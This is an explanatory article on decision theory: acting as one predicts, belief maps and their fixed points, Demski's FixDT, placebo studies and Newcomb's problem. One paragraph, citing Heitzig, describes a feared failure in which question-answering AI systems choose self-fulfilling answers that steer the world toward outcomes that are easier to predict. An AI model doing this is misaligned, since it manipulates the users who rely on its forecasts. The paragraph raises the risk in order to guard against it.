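# Acting as One Believes One Will Act: Self-Prediction, Expected Utility and Their Fixed Points

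## Two ways to choose, and beliefs that affect their own truth

Decision theory studies how an agent (anything that picks among acts, such as a person, firm or machine) should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. The standard rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility, roughly the one that does best on average. A much less familiar rule is to act as one believes one will act. Alex Mennen (2018) compared the two rules in *When wishful thinking works*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, and credited the idea to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

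The two rules are related, although the first is about getting good outcomes and the second only about matching a prediction. Under the second rule, almost any belief an agent has about its own act comes true. If the agent picks the best of these self-confirming beliefs, it does what the first rule recommends, under conditions that need some care. The argument requires expected utility and a way to describe beliefs that affect their own truth.

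### Expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not. A utility is a number that measures how strongly an agent prefers an outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* combines the two in a small example. A walker is deciding whether to bring an umbrella, and her credence in rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 for her, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with her hands free has 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she gets 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, which averages to 4, so she should take the umbrella.

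In general, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. Philosophers disagree about how to read "on the supposition" when an act is evidence for something that it does not cause. Carrying an umbrella neither causes nor indicates good weather, so the disagreement doesn't matter here.

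The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the walker minds the rain less, so the three outcomes have utilities of 4, 2 and 8. She still ranks them as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

In both versions the walker needs a credence about rain. She doesn't need one about whether she will take the umbrella.

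### Acting as predicted

The self-prediction rule uses only the agent's credences about what she will do. Under this rule, she performs each act with the probability she assigns to performing it. If the walker's credence that she will take the umbrella is 0.7, she takes it with probability 0.7. If she is certain that she will take it, she takes it.

| | Expected-utility rule | Self-prediction rule |
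|---|---|---|
| What the agent consults | The probabilities of outcomes given each act, and their utilities | Its credence about its own act |
| What the agent does | The act with the highest expected utility | Each act with the probability it believes it will do it |
| The walker, with the first set of utilities | Takes the umbrella (5 against 4) | Takes it with probability 0.7, if that is her credence |

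As advice, this rule seems seriously incomplete, because it doesn't specify which credence to start from. A walker who is convinced that she will leave her umbrella behind does so and gets wet six times in ten, yet she has followed the rule perfectly and predicted her own act correctly. Evidence can't easily settle the starting credence when the act depends on that credence. Some philosophers would object to using such credences at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view of Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is still deliberating about.

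It helps to put acts aside for a moment, because other beliefs can also bring about their own truth.

### The placebo that works if one believes in it

Mennen gives the example of a patient whose ailment responds to a placebo. The patient knows that the pill is a placebo, but it still works if and only if the patient believes it will. Whether the patient expects to be cured or not, that expectation will therefore be correct. Mennen thinks the patient may as well believe in the cure.

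Doctors have tried something like this. They call a pill that the patient knows to be inert an open-label placebo, and the evidence for it is positive but fairly weak. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, pooled 60 randomised trials with 4,648 participants. On average, people who took the placebo did better than the control groups by 0.35 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. The effect was 0.39 where participants rated themselves, and only 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, on physiological or behavioural measures. (Very few of those objective measures came from trials with patients, as opposed to healthy volunteers.)

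It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from belief. People given an open-label placebo are usually told that a positive attitude is not necessary, which is close to the opposite of Mennen's condition. Schaefer, Liedtke and Enge (2025), in *Roles of administration route, expectation, and belief in placebos*, used a condition closer to Mennen's. They gave healthy volunteers a saline nasal spray before showing them distressing pictures, and told the placebo group that the spray would dampen their reactions if they believed it would. Distress fell more in that group than among volunteers who got the same spray without the placebo label. But the benefit people expected did not predict the benefit they reported. Their belief in open-label placebos did predict it, weakly (a correlation of 0.29), but the experimenters asked about that belief after the pictures, when the volunteers already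 knew how they had felt.

So it is best to stipulate that, with the self-fulfilling pill, the chance of a cure depends on the patient's credence. What should the patient believe?

### The belief map and its fixed points

Let p be the patient's credence that the pill will work, and let f(p) be the probability that it will work if the patient's credence is p. The function f is the belief map. For example, if a thousand patients all have a credence of 0.9 and 800 of them recover, then f(0.9) = 0.8.

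Mennen defines f for any number of propositions. A belief μ is then a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the propositions being true or false. f(μ) is the distribution that would be correct if the agent held μ. The case of one proposition, where μ is the number p, shows most of what happens.

In this setting, a belief μ is correct if holding it produces the probabilities it assigns, that is, if f(μ) = μ. Such a μ is a fixed point of f. A correct belief can still be uncertain. If nine in ten of the patients with a credence of 0.9 recover, then 0.9 was the correct credence for all of them, including those who did not recover.

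Finding a correct belief is harder when the belief affects the event it predicts. An ordinary forecaster who announces 90% for events that happen 80% of the time is overconfident and should lower the forecast to 80%. But if the event responds to the forecast, that change might lower the frequency to 70% or raise it to 100%. The forecaster needs a forecast that is still correct after the event has responded to it.

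The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, thought that this difficulty ruled out economic forecasting, since any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the reply, which came about thirty years later. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that one can in principle find a prediction equal to the outcome it causes. In this report's terms, they argued that f has a fixed point.

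### Reading fixed points off a graph

The graph of the belief map f is a curve in a square, with the agent's credence along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. The curve runs from the left edge to the right edge. The two numbers are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the fixed points of f are the places where the curve meets this diagonal.

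A belief about tomorrow's weather gives the simplest curve. Rain has the same probability, say 0.6, whatever anybody thinks about it, so f is constant and its curve is a flat line that crosses the diagonal once, at 0.6. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target "forecast-invariant" if the forecast does not affect it, and such a target has exactly one correct forecast. Most of what people believe about the world is of this kind, at least approximately.

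Some influence of belief on outcome is not enough to change that picture. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes an event that drifts towards whatever an expert forecasts, with the formula

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)q.

Here q is the probability the event would have without the forecast's influence, and α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the forecast pulls the probability towards itself. With q = 0.6 and α = 0.5, a forecast of 0.9 raises the probability to 0.75, so the forecast partly fulfils itself but is still wrong. The only correct forecast is 0.6, and the same holds for every α below 1. At α = 1, the curve lies on the diagonal, so every credence is a fixed point. The self-prediction rule sets α = 1 for an agent's own acts.

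A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. The same paper has a formula for elections in which a confident forecast makes the result closer, because supporters of the apparent winner stay at home. Suppose that a candidate would win with probability 0.8 if the forecast had no effect. Under the formula, announcing that the candidate is certain to win lowers the probability to 0.5, and announcing 0.8 lowers it to about 0.69, so both forecasts are wrong. The announced probability matches the resulting one only near 0.73, so an expert who announces that figure is right.

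For the placebo, the curve has to be steep in the middle. Suppose that patients with a credence of 0.3 or less recover with probability 0.1, that patients with a credence of 0.7 or more recover with probability 0.9, and that the probability rises in a straight line in between. This curve crosses the diagonal, where credence equals the probability of recovery, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All three credences are correct, and no further fact about the pill would show that one is more accurate than the others.

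A curve can also miss the diagonal altogether. Consider the proposition "my credence in this proposition is below 0.5". If the agent's credence is below 0.5, the proposition is true and should have had probability 1. If the credence is 0.5 or more, the proposition is false and should have had probability 0. The curve runs along the top of the square and drops to the bottom at the halfway point, jumping over the diagonal, so no credence is correct. The curve can miss the diagonal only because it jumps. Mennen compares a proposition whose probability is always 1 − p, where p is the agent's credence. Its probability also falls as the credence rises, but gradually, so a credence of 0.5 is correct.

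### Picking one of several correct beliefs

When f has several fixed points, accuracy alone can't determine which one to believe, but utility can be used to choose among them. Abram Demski developed this idea into a decision theory in *FixDT*, a post of 30 November 2023. Garrabrant coined the name, which stands for "fixed-point decision theory".

Decision theorists normally begin with an agent that already has credences. Demski points out that this doesn't work for magic that works only if one believes in it, because the agent would be stuck with whichever belief it happened to start with. So Demski's agent starts with a belief map and uses it to select its credences. The epistemic constraint requires the agent to choose a fixed point of f, and the instrumental constraint requires it to choose the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

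The instrumental constraint allows a good deal less than the phrase "wishful thinking" suggests, because it only selects among fixed points. Suppose that the patient gives a cure a utility of 10 and no cure a utility of 0. The three fixed points then have expected utilities of 1, 5 and 9, so the patient should adopt a credence of 0.9. Certainty would be a mistake, however pleasant, because a patient who was certain of recovering would recover with probability 0.9. In the weather case there is only one fixed point, so the constraint makes no difference, and a walker who would love a dry day must still have a credence of 0.6 in rain.

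Mennen takes f to give the true probabilities that would result from each belief, while Demski takes it to be primarily the agent's own view of how the world responds, which can be wrong. A patient who thinks the pill works one time in ten regardless of belief sees only one fixed point, at 0.1, and adopts it. One in ten such patients then recovers, as predicted, so the results give them no evidence of the better fixed point at 0.9.

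Both authors extend the idea from cures to acts. Demski imagines a robot with its motor wired directly to its credence that the motor will run. A link like this, which turns a credence about an act into the act, is called an actuator. If the motor runs with exactly the probability the robot assigns to its running, the link is a copying actuator, and the robot follows the self-prediction rule by construction. The robot then has no separate step of deciding what to do, because the credence it settles on sets the probability that the motor runs.

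## Acting as one predicts: why every plan confirms itself

A robot with one motor and a copying actuator is correct whatever credence it has that the motor will run. But an agent usually has several acts to choose from, and each act can lead to several outcomes, with the agent's beliefs having no effect on which one follows. So some parts of its belief about its future come true because it holds them, while other parts are true or false regardless.

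### Acts and their consequences

Let P(o|a) be the chance of outcome o if the agent does act a. The agent's belief μ assigns a probability μ(a, o) to each combination of an act and an outcome. Its credence in the act alone is the sum over the outcomes:

q(a) = Σ μ(a, o).

With a copying actuator, the agent performs a with probability q(a), and o then follows with chance P(o|a). If the agent holds μ, the correct probabilities are therefore

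f(μ)(a, o) = q(a) · P(o|a).

The belief μ affects the right-hand side only through q. The actual chances have replaced the agent's opinions about what its acts lead to.

A fixed point must satisfy μ(a, o) = q(a) · P(o|a) for every act and outcome. Any set of non-negative numbers q(a) that add up to 1 gives a belief through this formula. The chances P(o|a) for each act add up to 1, so the credence in act a under this belief is again q(a), and f returns the belief unchanged. It is the only fixed point with those act credences, because q and the chances determine every number in it. Each q therefore has exactly one fixed point, which is why, as Mennen notes, an agent that follows the self-prediction rule has so many.

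With n acts and m outcomes, a belief consists of nm probabilities that add up to 1, so nm − 1 of them can vary independently. If the agent gives every act positive probability, correctness fixes m − 1 numbers for each act, or n(m − 1) in all. That leaves n − 1 numbers free, and these are the agent's credences about what it will do.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey made a similar distinction in 1929. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) quotes his remark that one can have a degree of belief in a consequence given an act without having a definite degree of belief in the act. Ramsey's reason was that a deliberating agent isn't trying to discover whether the act will happen, since she can make it happen or not.

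Dividing μ(a, o) by q(a) recovers the chance P(o|a) only if q(a) is above zero. An agent that is certain of doing C can therefore hold a correct belief that contains no information about what A would have led to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. It assumes that the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero, an assumption called a "grain of uncertainty". Demski's agent doesn't need that assumption, because it starts from the whole belief map, which also covers beliefs under which it might do A.

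### An example with three acts

Let A be a gamble that yields a utility of 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 10. B is certain to yield 6, and C 0.

Suppose the agent's credences in doing A, B and C are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At the fixed point with these credences, the agent assigns probability 0.02 to taking A and winning, 0.18 to taking A and losing, 0.3 to taking B and 0.5 to taking C. The expected utility is 0.02 × 100 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8.

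If the agent faces this choice a thousand times and always holds this belief, it will take A about 200 times, winning about 20 of those gambles, B about 300 times and C about 500 times. Its predictions will match this record. Another agent, which is certain each time that it will do C, will also predict correctly, but it will do C a thousand times and get nothing.

Mistakes about consequences do show up in the record. Suppose the agent has the same act credences but thinks A wins half the time. It expects 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 6 = 11.8 from each choice and about 100 wins in a thousand choices, but gets about 20. It should lower its credence that A wins, and it can do so without changing its credences about which act it will perform. Applying f once makes the whole correction, and applying it again changes nothing.

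A fixed point in this example has an expected utility of 10q(A) + 6q(B), so an agent with correct beliefs can have an expected utility anywhere from 0 to 10.

### The same choice under the expected-utility rule

An agent that follows the expected-utility rule compares 10, 6 and 0 and takes A. Suppose it also has credences about what it will do, but they don't affect what it does. Whatever it believes, it takes A and wins with chance 0.1, so its belief map is constant, like the map for tomorrow's weather, and has a single fixed point.

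| Credences in A, B and C | Expected utility if the agent acts on them | Correct under the self-prediction rule? | Correct under the expected-utility rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.8 | Yes | No, the agent takes A |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Yes | No, the agent takes A |
| 0, 1, 0 | 6 | Yes | No, the agent takes A |
| 1, 0, 0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

If B yielded 10 instead of 6, it would tie with A, and the expected-utility rule would allow either act. The correct credences in A and B would then depend on how the agent breaks the tie, but the correct credence in C would still be 0. An agent that follows the expected-utility rule can predict itself correctly only if it puts all its credence on the best acts.

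Meulemans and colleagues show how such an agent could come to predict itself. They split its beliefs into a self-model, which predicts its acts, and an environment model, which predicts what it will observe after each act. Their optimally planning agent uses the environment model and ignores the self-model. But the self-model keeps learning from what the agent does, and it converges to the agent's actual behaviour if the agent's initial beliefs gave some weight to the truth. If an agent like this started with a credence of 0.5 in C, it would see itself take A repeatedly, and its credence in C would shrink to match its choices. A copying actuator would instead make the agent's choices match its credence.

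An agent can also use predictions of its later acts to choose its present one. Meulemans and colleagues describe a simpler planner that chooses its next act by expected utility and relies on its self-model to predict what it will do after that. Someone deciding whether to buy a year's gym membership does much the same when she asks herself how often she will really go. Ramsey also allowed that a person can treat her own future act as something to find out, but only by regarding her future self as if it were separate from her.

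### Why correctness gives no guidance

Good self-prediction does not by itself produce good choices. Someone who expects to lie in bed all morning, and then does, has predicted herself perfectly. A short forum post, *On decision-prediction fixed points*, argues that weakness of will is a failure of self-prediction and should not exist in people who can predict themselves well enough. A commenter objected that predicting one's laziness doesn't stop it. The post's own example also supports this objection, because both groups in it are right about themselves: people who think they are competent work on improving and become more competent, while people who think they are incompetent don't try and get worse.

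It doesn't help to search for a correct belief mechanically, by starting from some belief and adjusting it until it agrees with its own consequences. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) points out that the fixed point such a search reaches depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. With a copying actuator, the result depends entirely on the starting point. Applying f repeatedly reaches a fixed point after one step and leaves the agent's initial act credences unchanged.

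Another idea is to prefer the belief that gives the most accurate predictions, since some correct beliefs are more certain than others. In the example, this would lead the agent away from the best act. Suppose we score the agent by the squared difference between its credence that it will get 100 and the outcome (1 if it gets 100, 0 if it doesn't). An agent that is certain of doing A has a credence of 0.1, so its average error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. An agent that is certain of doing B or C has an error of 0. B and C therefore score better than A, and they score equally well even though B is worth 6 more than C.

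Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries that AI systems meant only to answer questions might develop this kind of preference and favor worlds that are easier to predict. He imagines a founder who asks such a system how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 or 0.9 would prove correct, and so would 0.8, though only precariously. The question gives no reason to pick one of these numbers over the others, and Heitzig concludes that choosing among them "is an act".

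His remedy is for the system to report a set of probabilities determined by a rule set in advance, so that the system has nothing left to choose. This might suit an adviser, since the founder can choose for herself. It is less useful for a robot with a copying actuator, which needs a single probability to copy.

### What evidence can settle

An agent with a copying actuator can use evidence to settle some questions, such as how often A wins or whether the actuator works. But once it knows these things, all it knows about its own act is a set of conditionals: if its credence in A is 0.2, it will do A with probability 0.2; if its credence is 0.9, it will do A with probability 0.9; and so on. These are all true together, and they don't favour any particular credence.

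An agent's past behaviour does not single out one correct self-prediction. Suppose the agent did C on 950 of the last thousand occasions. If it concludes that it will do C with probability 0.95, it will be right, but it will also be right if it becomes certain that it will do A this time. The record reflects the credences it held on those occasions, and an observer might reasonably expect it to settle on similar ones again. The observer would then be predicting which fixed point the agent will adopt, and the agent would still be correct if it adopted a different one.

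Human choices may sometimes have this structure. The philosopher David Velleman thinks that people want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them an extra motive to do what they expect to do. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this view with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. If she is nearly undecided, the extra motive could tip the balance either way. Suppose her partner tells her that she will go to bed. If she believes it, she goes, but she would have stayed up if she had believed she would.

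Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom", meaning that Tamsin can affirm either of two incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong. But if she had evidence that someone had glued her to her armchair, she couldn't expect believing that she will go to bed to make it true. Such evidence changes the belief map, and so which beliefs are fixed points.

The philosopher Jim Joyce holds a related principle, the Evidential Autonomy Thesis. As Liu and Price report it, a rational agent who is still deliberating may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. It is a separate question whether this justifies her in forming a belief about what she will do, and Fernandes argues that such a belief is justified at most once she has formed it. For a copying actuator, the mathematics supports only the claim that the belief will be correct.

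### Acts as whatever responds to belief

So far, the agent has had a list of acts, as in an ordinary decision problem. In *FixDT*, Demski argues that the agent doesn't need one.

An agent that selects its credences and also acts in the ordinary way makes two decisions. It selects a fixed point, then uses a separate rule to choose an act based on the resulting probabilities. Demski finds this inelegant. Wiring the motors to the credences removes the second decision. The motor's output needn't match the credence exactly, as long as the motor runs at one fixed point and doesn't run at another.

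On this picture, an act is just a part of the world that responds to the agent's credences. Demski sees no difference in kind between typing a sentence and stationing troops, because the fingers react to what the writer expects them to type and the troops react to where the general expects them to go. By the same standard, the cure in Mennen's placebo example is something the patient does, even though people wouldn't normally list "recover" as an available act.

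For an event to "respond to" a forecast, its probability must differ between fixed points; being affected by the forecast is not enough. If an event's probability moves halfway towards an expert's forecast, the forecast affects the event, but only one forecast is correct, so an expert who must be correct has no choice about it. Suppose a robot has beliefs about both its motor and tomorrow's rain. The correct credence in rain is 0.6 at every fixed point, while the correct credence in the motor running can be anything from 0 to 1. We can tell from the fixed points that the robot controls the motor and not the rain, without labelling either an act beforehand.

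So the limits of what an agent can do need not be the limits of its body. If a person's arm is paralysed, her expectation that it will rise doesn't raise it, so raising it is not one of her acts. A general's expectation can move an army that is many miles away. But the agent can use these facts only if the belief map contains them, and Demski doubts that an agent could learn all of them from experience.

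## Choosing the best fixed point: when it gives back the standard rule

An agent with a copying actuator predicts itself correctly whatever it expects to do, so it can choose among these expectations by their consequences. Under the best-fixed-point rule, it adopts the fixed point with the highest expected utility. Mennen says in one sentence that an agent following this rule takes the act with the highest expected utility. A few lines of algebra prove this and show which conditions it depends on.

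### The value of a fixed point

At the fixed point with act credences q, the agent assigns probability q(a) · P(o|a) to doing a and getting o. Its expected utility V(q) comes from multiplying each of these probabilities by the utility of the outcome and adding up over all acts and outcomes:

V(q) = Σ q(a) · P(o|a) · U(o).

For any one act, the terms P(o|a) · U(o) add up to EU(a), the expected utility of that act. So

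V(q) = Σ q(a) · EU(a),

where the sum now runs over the acts alone.

The value of a fixed point is therefore an average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by the agent's credences. This average is highest only when all the weight is on the act or acts with the highest expected utility. If one act is better than the rest, the best fixed point is certainty of doing that act, and the copying actuator then performs it. If several acts tie for best, the agent can divide its credence among them in any way. In both cases the agent does something that the expected-utility rule allows, and every act the rule allows corresponds to a best fixed point.

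In the earlier example with the gamble A, V(q) = 10q(A) + 6q(B). Because V is linear in q, moving 0.1 of credence from B to A adds 0.4 to the expected utility whatever credences the agent starts with. So the agent has a reason to keep moving credence to A until none is left elsewhere.

The agent saves no work by choosing a belief instead of an act. To compare the fixed points, it still needs the chances and utilities for every act, which are exactly what the expected-utility rule needs.

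### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes a copying actuator, but it also works for some others. If a motor runs whenever the robot's credence that it will run is above 0.75, and otherwise stays off, the only fixed points are credences of 0 and 1, and the robot can still pick the better of the two. The proof requires only that certainty of the best act is a fixed point and that no other fixed point is worth more.

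A slightly unreliable copying actuator doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the agent has only two options, A and B, and the actuator copies the agent's credence nine times in ten and tosses a fair coin the rest of the time. With a credence of q in A, the agent does A with probability 0.9q + 0.05. This equals q only at q = 0.5, so the agent has a single fixed point, worth 8. An agent that picks A by the expected-utility rule and acts through equally unreliable machinery does A with probability 0.95 and gets 9.8 on average. That is 0.2 less than it would get with reliable machinery, while the same fault lowers the first agent's average by 2.

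The proof also assumes that an agent's utility doesn't depend on its credence. Someone might enjoy the suspense of not knowing what she will do. Let her credence in A be q and in B be 1 − q, and let the suspense add 20q(1 − q) to her utility. Then

V(q) = 6 + 4q + 20q(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 0.6, where it is 13.2. Certainty of A would give her only 10. Yet at any given credence A is still worth 4 more than B, so someone who treated her credence as given and applied the expected-utility rule would take A every time.

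A mistaken belief map has a different effect. If the agent wrongly thinks that A wins one time in twenty, it values A at 5 and becomes certain of doing B. An agent that used the expected-utility rule with the same mistaken chance would also do B. The two rules still agree, but on the worse act, so a correct map matters for choosing well and not for the agreement between the rules. (Whether an agent can discover such a mistake about an act it never tries depends on how it learns.)

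The remaining assumption is that the outcome depends on the act and not on the credence, so the same EU(a) appears at every fixed point. Without this assumption, the best-fixed-point rule can differ from one well-known version of the expected-utility rule. The standard example is Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

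To fit this to the belief map, let q be the agent's credence that it will take one box, and suppose the predictor reads this credence and fills the opaque box with probability q. If utility is measured in dollars, one-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000q and two-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000q + 1,000, so two-boxing is better by 1,000 at every credence.

With a copying actuator, every q still gives exactly one fixed point. Its value is

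V(q) = q · 1,000,000q + (1 − q) · (1,000,000q + 1,000) = 1,000 + 999,000q.

This is highest at q = 1, so the best-fixed-point rule requires the agent to become certain of one-boxing. The agent then takes one box and gets $1,000,000. An agent certain of two-boxing predicts itself just as accurately but gets $1,000.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the same structure with smaller prizes. The opaque box holds 10 with probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing, and taking the second box adds 5. Two-boxing pays more under any fixed policy, but the best policy is to always one-box. The predictor in that paper responds to the agent's policy, which is the agent's probabilities of acting each way, whereas the one above responds to the agent's credence. A copying actuator makes the two equal.

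The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It fills the box with probability 0.75 for a one-boxer and 0.25 for a two-boxer, so one-boxing yields $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. If the predictor's accuracy is r, and the chance of a full box rises linearly with the credence in one-boxing, certainty of one-boxing is the best fixed point whenever r is above 0.5005. This threshold depends on the relative size of the two prizes, and would be 0.55 if the transparent box held $100,000 instead of $1,000.

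V is a straight line in all these versions, so its highest point is at one end. If the outcome depends on the credence in a more complicated way, the best fixed point may be a mixture of acts even when one act is always worth more than the other. Bell and colleagues construct an example in which both acts lose value steeply as the agent becomes more predictable. If q is the probability of the first act, the first act is worth 1 − 100(q − 0.5)² and the second is worth −100(q − 0.5)². The first act is worth 1 more at every q, but V(q) = q − 100(q − 0.5)² is highest at q = 0.505, where it is about 0.5. An agent certain of the first act would get −24.

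### Which standard rule?

Philosophers disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, and the disagreement comes from the phrase "on the supposition that the agent does A" in the definition of expected utility. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out the two main readings in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let s be a state of the world that the act doesn't influence, such as the contents of the opaque box, and let U(a, s) be the expected utility of doing a in that state. The evidential expected utility of an act is

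Σ P(s|a) · U(a, s),

and its causal expected utility is

Σ P(s) · U(a, s).

In the evidential formula, the agent treats its act as evidence about the state. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so evidential decision theory recommends it. In the causal formula, the agent uses the same probability of a full box for both acts, because nothing it does now can change the contents. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more, so causal decision theory recommends it. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

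In ordinary problems, such as the walker's, the act is no evidence about the state, so P(s|a) = P(s). The formulas then agree, and the best-fixed-point rule recovers both versions of the expected-utility rule. In the Newcomb problem above, it gives the same answer as evidential decision theory, but this doesn't show that the two rules are equivalent.

That conclusion would be premature, because the agent comes to one-box in a different way. Suppose it has settled on a credence of 0.7 in one-boxing, and knows this. It then knows that the box is full with probability 0.7, whichever act the actuator produces. Given this belief, one-boxing is no longer evidence of a full box, so even the evidential formula gives two-boxing a value $1,000 higher. The same is true at every fixed point with q between 0 and 1.

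This point is closely related to the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* attributes the defence to Ellery Eells, who argued that an agent's beliefs and desires are a common cause of its choice and of the prediction. Once the agent knows its beliefs and desires, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. Critics reply that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires that well, or don't know how these produce their choices.

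The best-fixed-point rule selects one-boxing by comparing beliefs. Moving from q = 0 to q = 1 changes the credence that the predictor reads, and so changes the contents of the box. A causal decision theorist could accept this comparison, because if the act is adopting a credence and the predictor fills the box after reading it, adopting q = 1 causes the box to be full. The causal theorist's objection concerns the later moment when the box is already full and the agent could take the other one too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, defenders of causal decision theory can say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, although one-boxing itself is irrational. But an agent with a copying actuator has no separate moment at which to make that later choice.

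The recommendation therefore depends on whether the credence influences the state. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that relies on the agent's DNA at birth, so no belief the agent adopts now can affect the prediction. If the box is full with probability c whatever the agent believes, the value of a fixed point is 1,000,000c + 1,000(1 − q). This is highest at q = 0, so the best-fixed-point rule recommends two-boxing.

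The same happens in a case that critics use against evidential decision theory. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent is handed a kitten and would enjoy petting it, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite. Suppose petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10, and that 40% of those who pet kittens have it, 10% of those who don't, and 20% of people overall. Under the evidential formula, petting scores −3 and holding back scores −1, so holding back is better. Under the causal formula, the scores are −1 and −2, so petting is better. Expecting to pet the kitten doesn't affect whether the agent has the parasite, so the risk is 20% at every fixed point, and the best one is where the agent is certain it will pet the kitten.

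| Decision | Evidential rule | Causal rule | Best fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, first set of utilities | Take it | Take it | Take it |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor reads the credence | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor reads DNA | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Kitten and parasite | Don't pet | Pet | Pet |

The last column uses Mennen's causal reading, in which f(μ) gives the probabilities that would result from holding μ. f(μ) could also give the probabilities that an observer would assign on learning that the agent holds μ. If people with one-boxing DNA tend to expect to one-box, the observer would take a high credence in one-boxing as evidence of a full box, and the third row could change to "one box". Demski allows both readings. The choice between them extends the old dispute about whether to judge acts by what they cause or by what they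 are evidence of to the construction of f.

In general, the best-fixed-point rule probably most closely matches what Cooper and colleagues call *ex ante* policy optimisation, which means doing what one would have wanted to commit to before the problem began, allowing for everything that depends on one's policy. They ask whether a causal decision theorist could arrive at the same policies while still choosing act by act. One way is for the agent to suspect that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If it gives this a credence of 0.5, one-boxing has a one-half chance of causing the million to appear and a one-half chance of forgoing $1,000, so the causal rule recommends one-boxing, with a net advantage of $499,500.

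Cooper and colleagues prove that this kind of reconciliation is possible in a fairly wide range of cases. If the agent's surroundings depend on its policy through differentiable functions, the causal rule permits every *ex ante* optimal policy under some beliefs about where the agent might be located, though it may also permit worse policies. If the dependence is discontinuous, no reasonable beliefs about location achieve this in some cases.

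### Why not adopt a false belief that works better?

The best-fixed-point rule compares only correct beliefs, and this restriction is open to question. Suppose confidence helps a candidate at an interview, so that her chance of success is 0.2 + 0.6x when her credence in success is x. The only fixed point is 0.5, but if she were certain of success, her chance would be 0.8. If she cares about getting the job and not about the accuracy of her beliefs, she would seem to do better by being certain.

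Mennen anticipated this objection and offered a possible answer. The candidate chooses certainty because she sees that it would give her a chance of 0.8. But then she really believes that her chance is 0.8. The interview responds to this belief, so her chance is f(0.8) = 0.68. In general, someone who chooses μ because it would lead to f(μ) already believes f(μ), so the resulting probabilities are f(f(μ)).

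If she then notices that her chance has become 0.68 and believes it, her chance becomes 0.608. Repeating this brings it to about 0.565, and so on. Each step multiplies its distance from 0.5 by 0.6, so after ten steps her chance is about 0.503. Only a credence of 0.5 stays the same when she takes into account how it affects her chance.

This answer works as long as the candidate's reasoning and her performance depend on the same credence. She can't reason her way to certainty while knowing that the certainty is mistaken. But certainty would still help her if she had it. A coach who could make candidates certain of success, by flattery or hypnosis, would raise the success rate from 500 in a thousand to 800. The candidate could hire the coach herself, provided the treatment made her forget why she wanted it. So the argument limits which beliefs an agent can adopt by thinking about their effects,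 but it doesn't settle whether true beliefs are the most useful ones to have.

The argument also doesn't apply to predictions that a forecaster can announce without believing them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* uses the same function f, but its input is an expert's report and its output is what the expert believes once the report is public. An expert can report certainty while believing the probability is 0.8, without being confused. The paper is about which report such an expert will make to maximize the expected score for accuracy, under a scoring rule that would reward honesty if reports had no influence.

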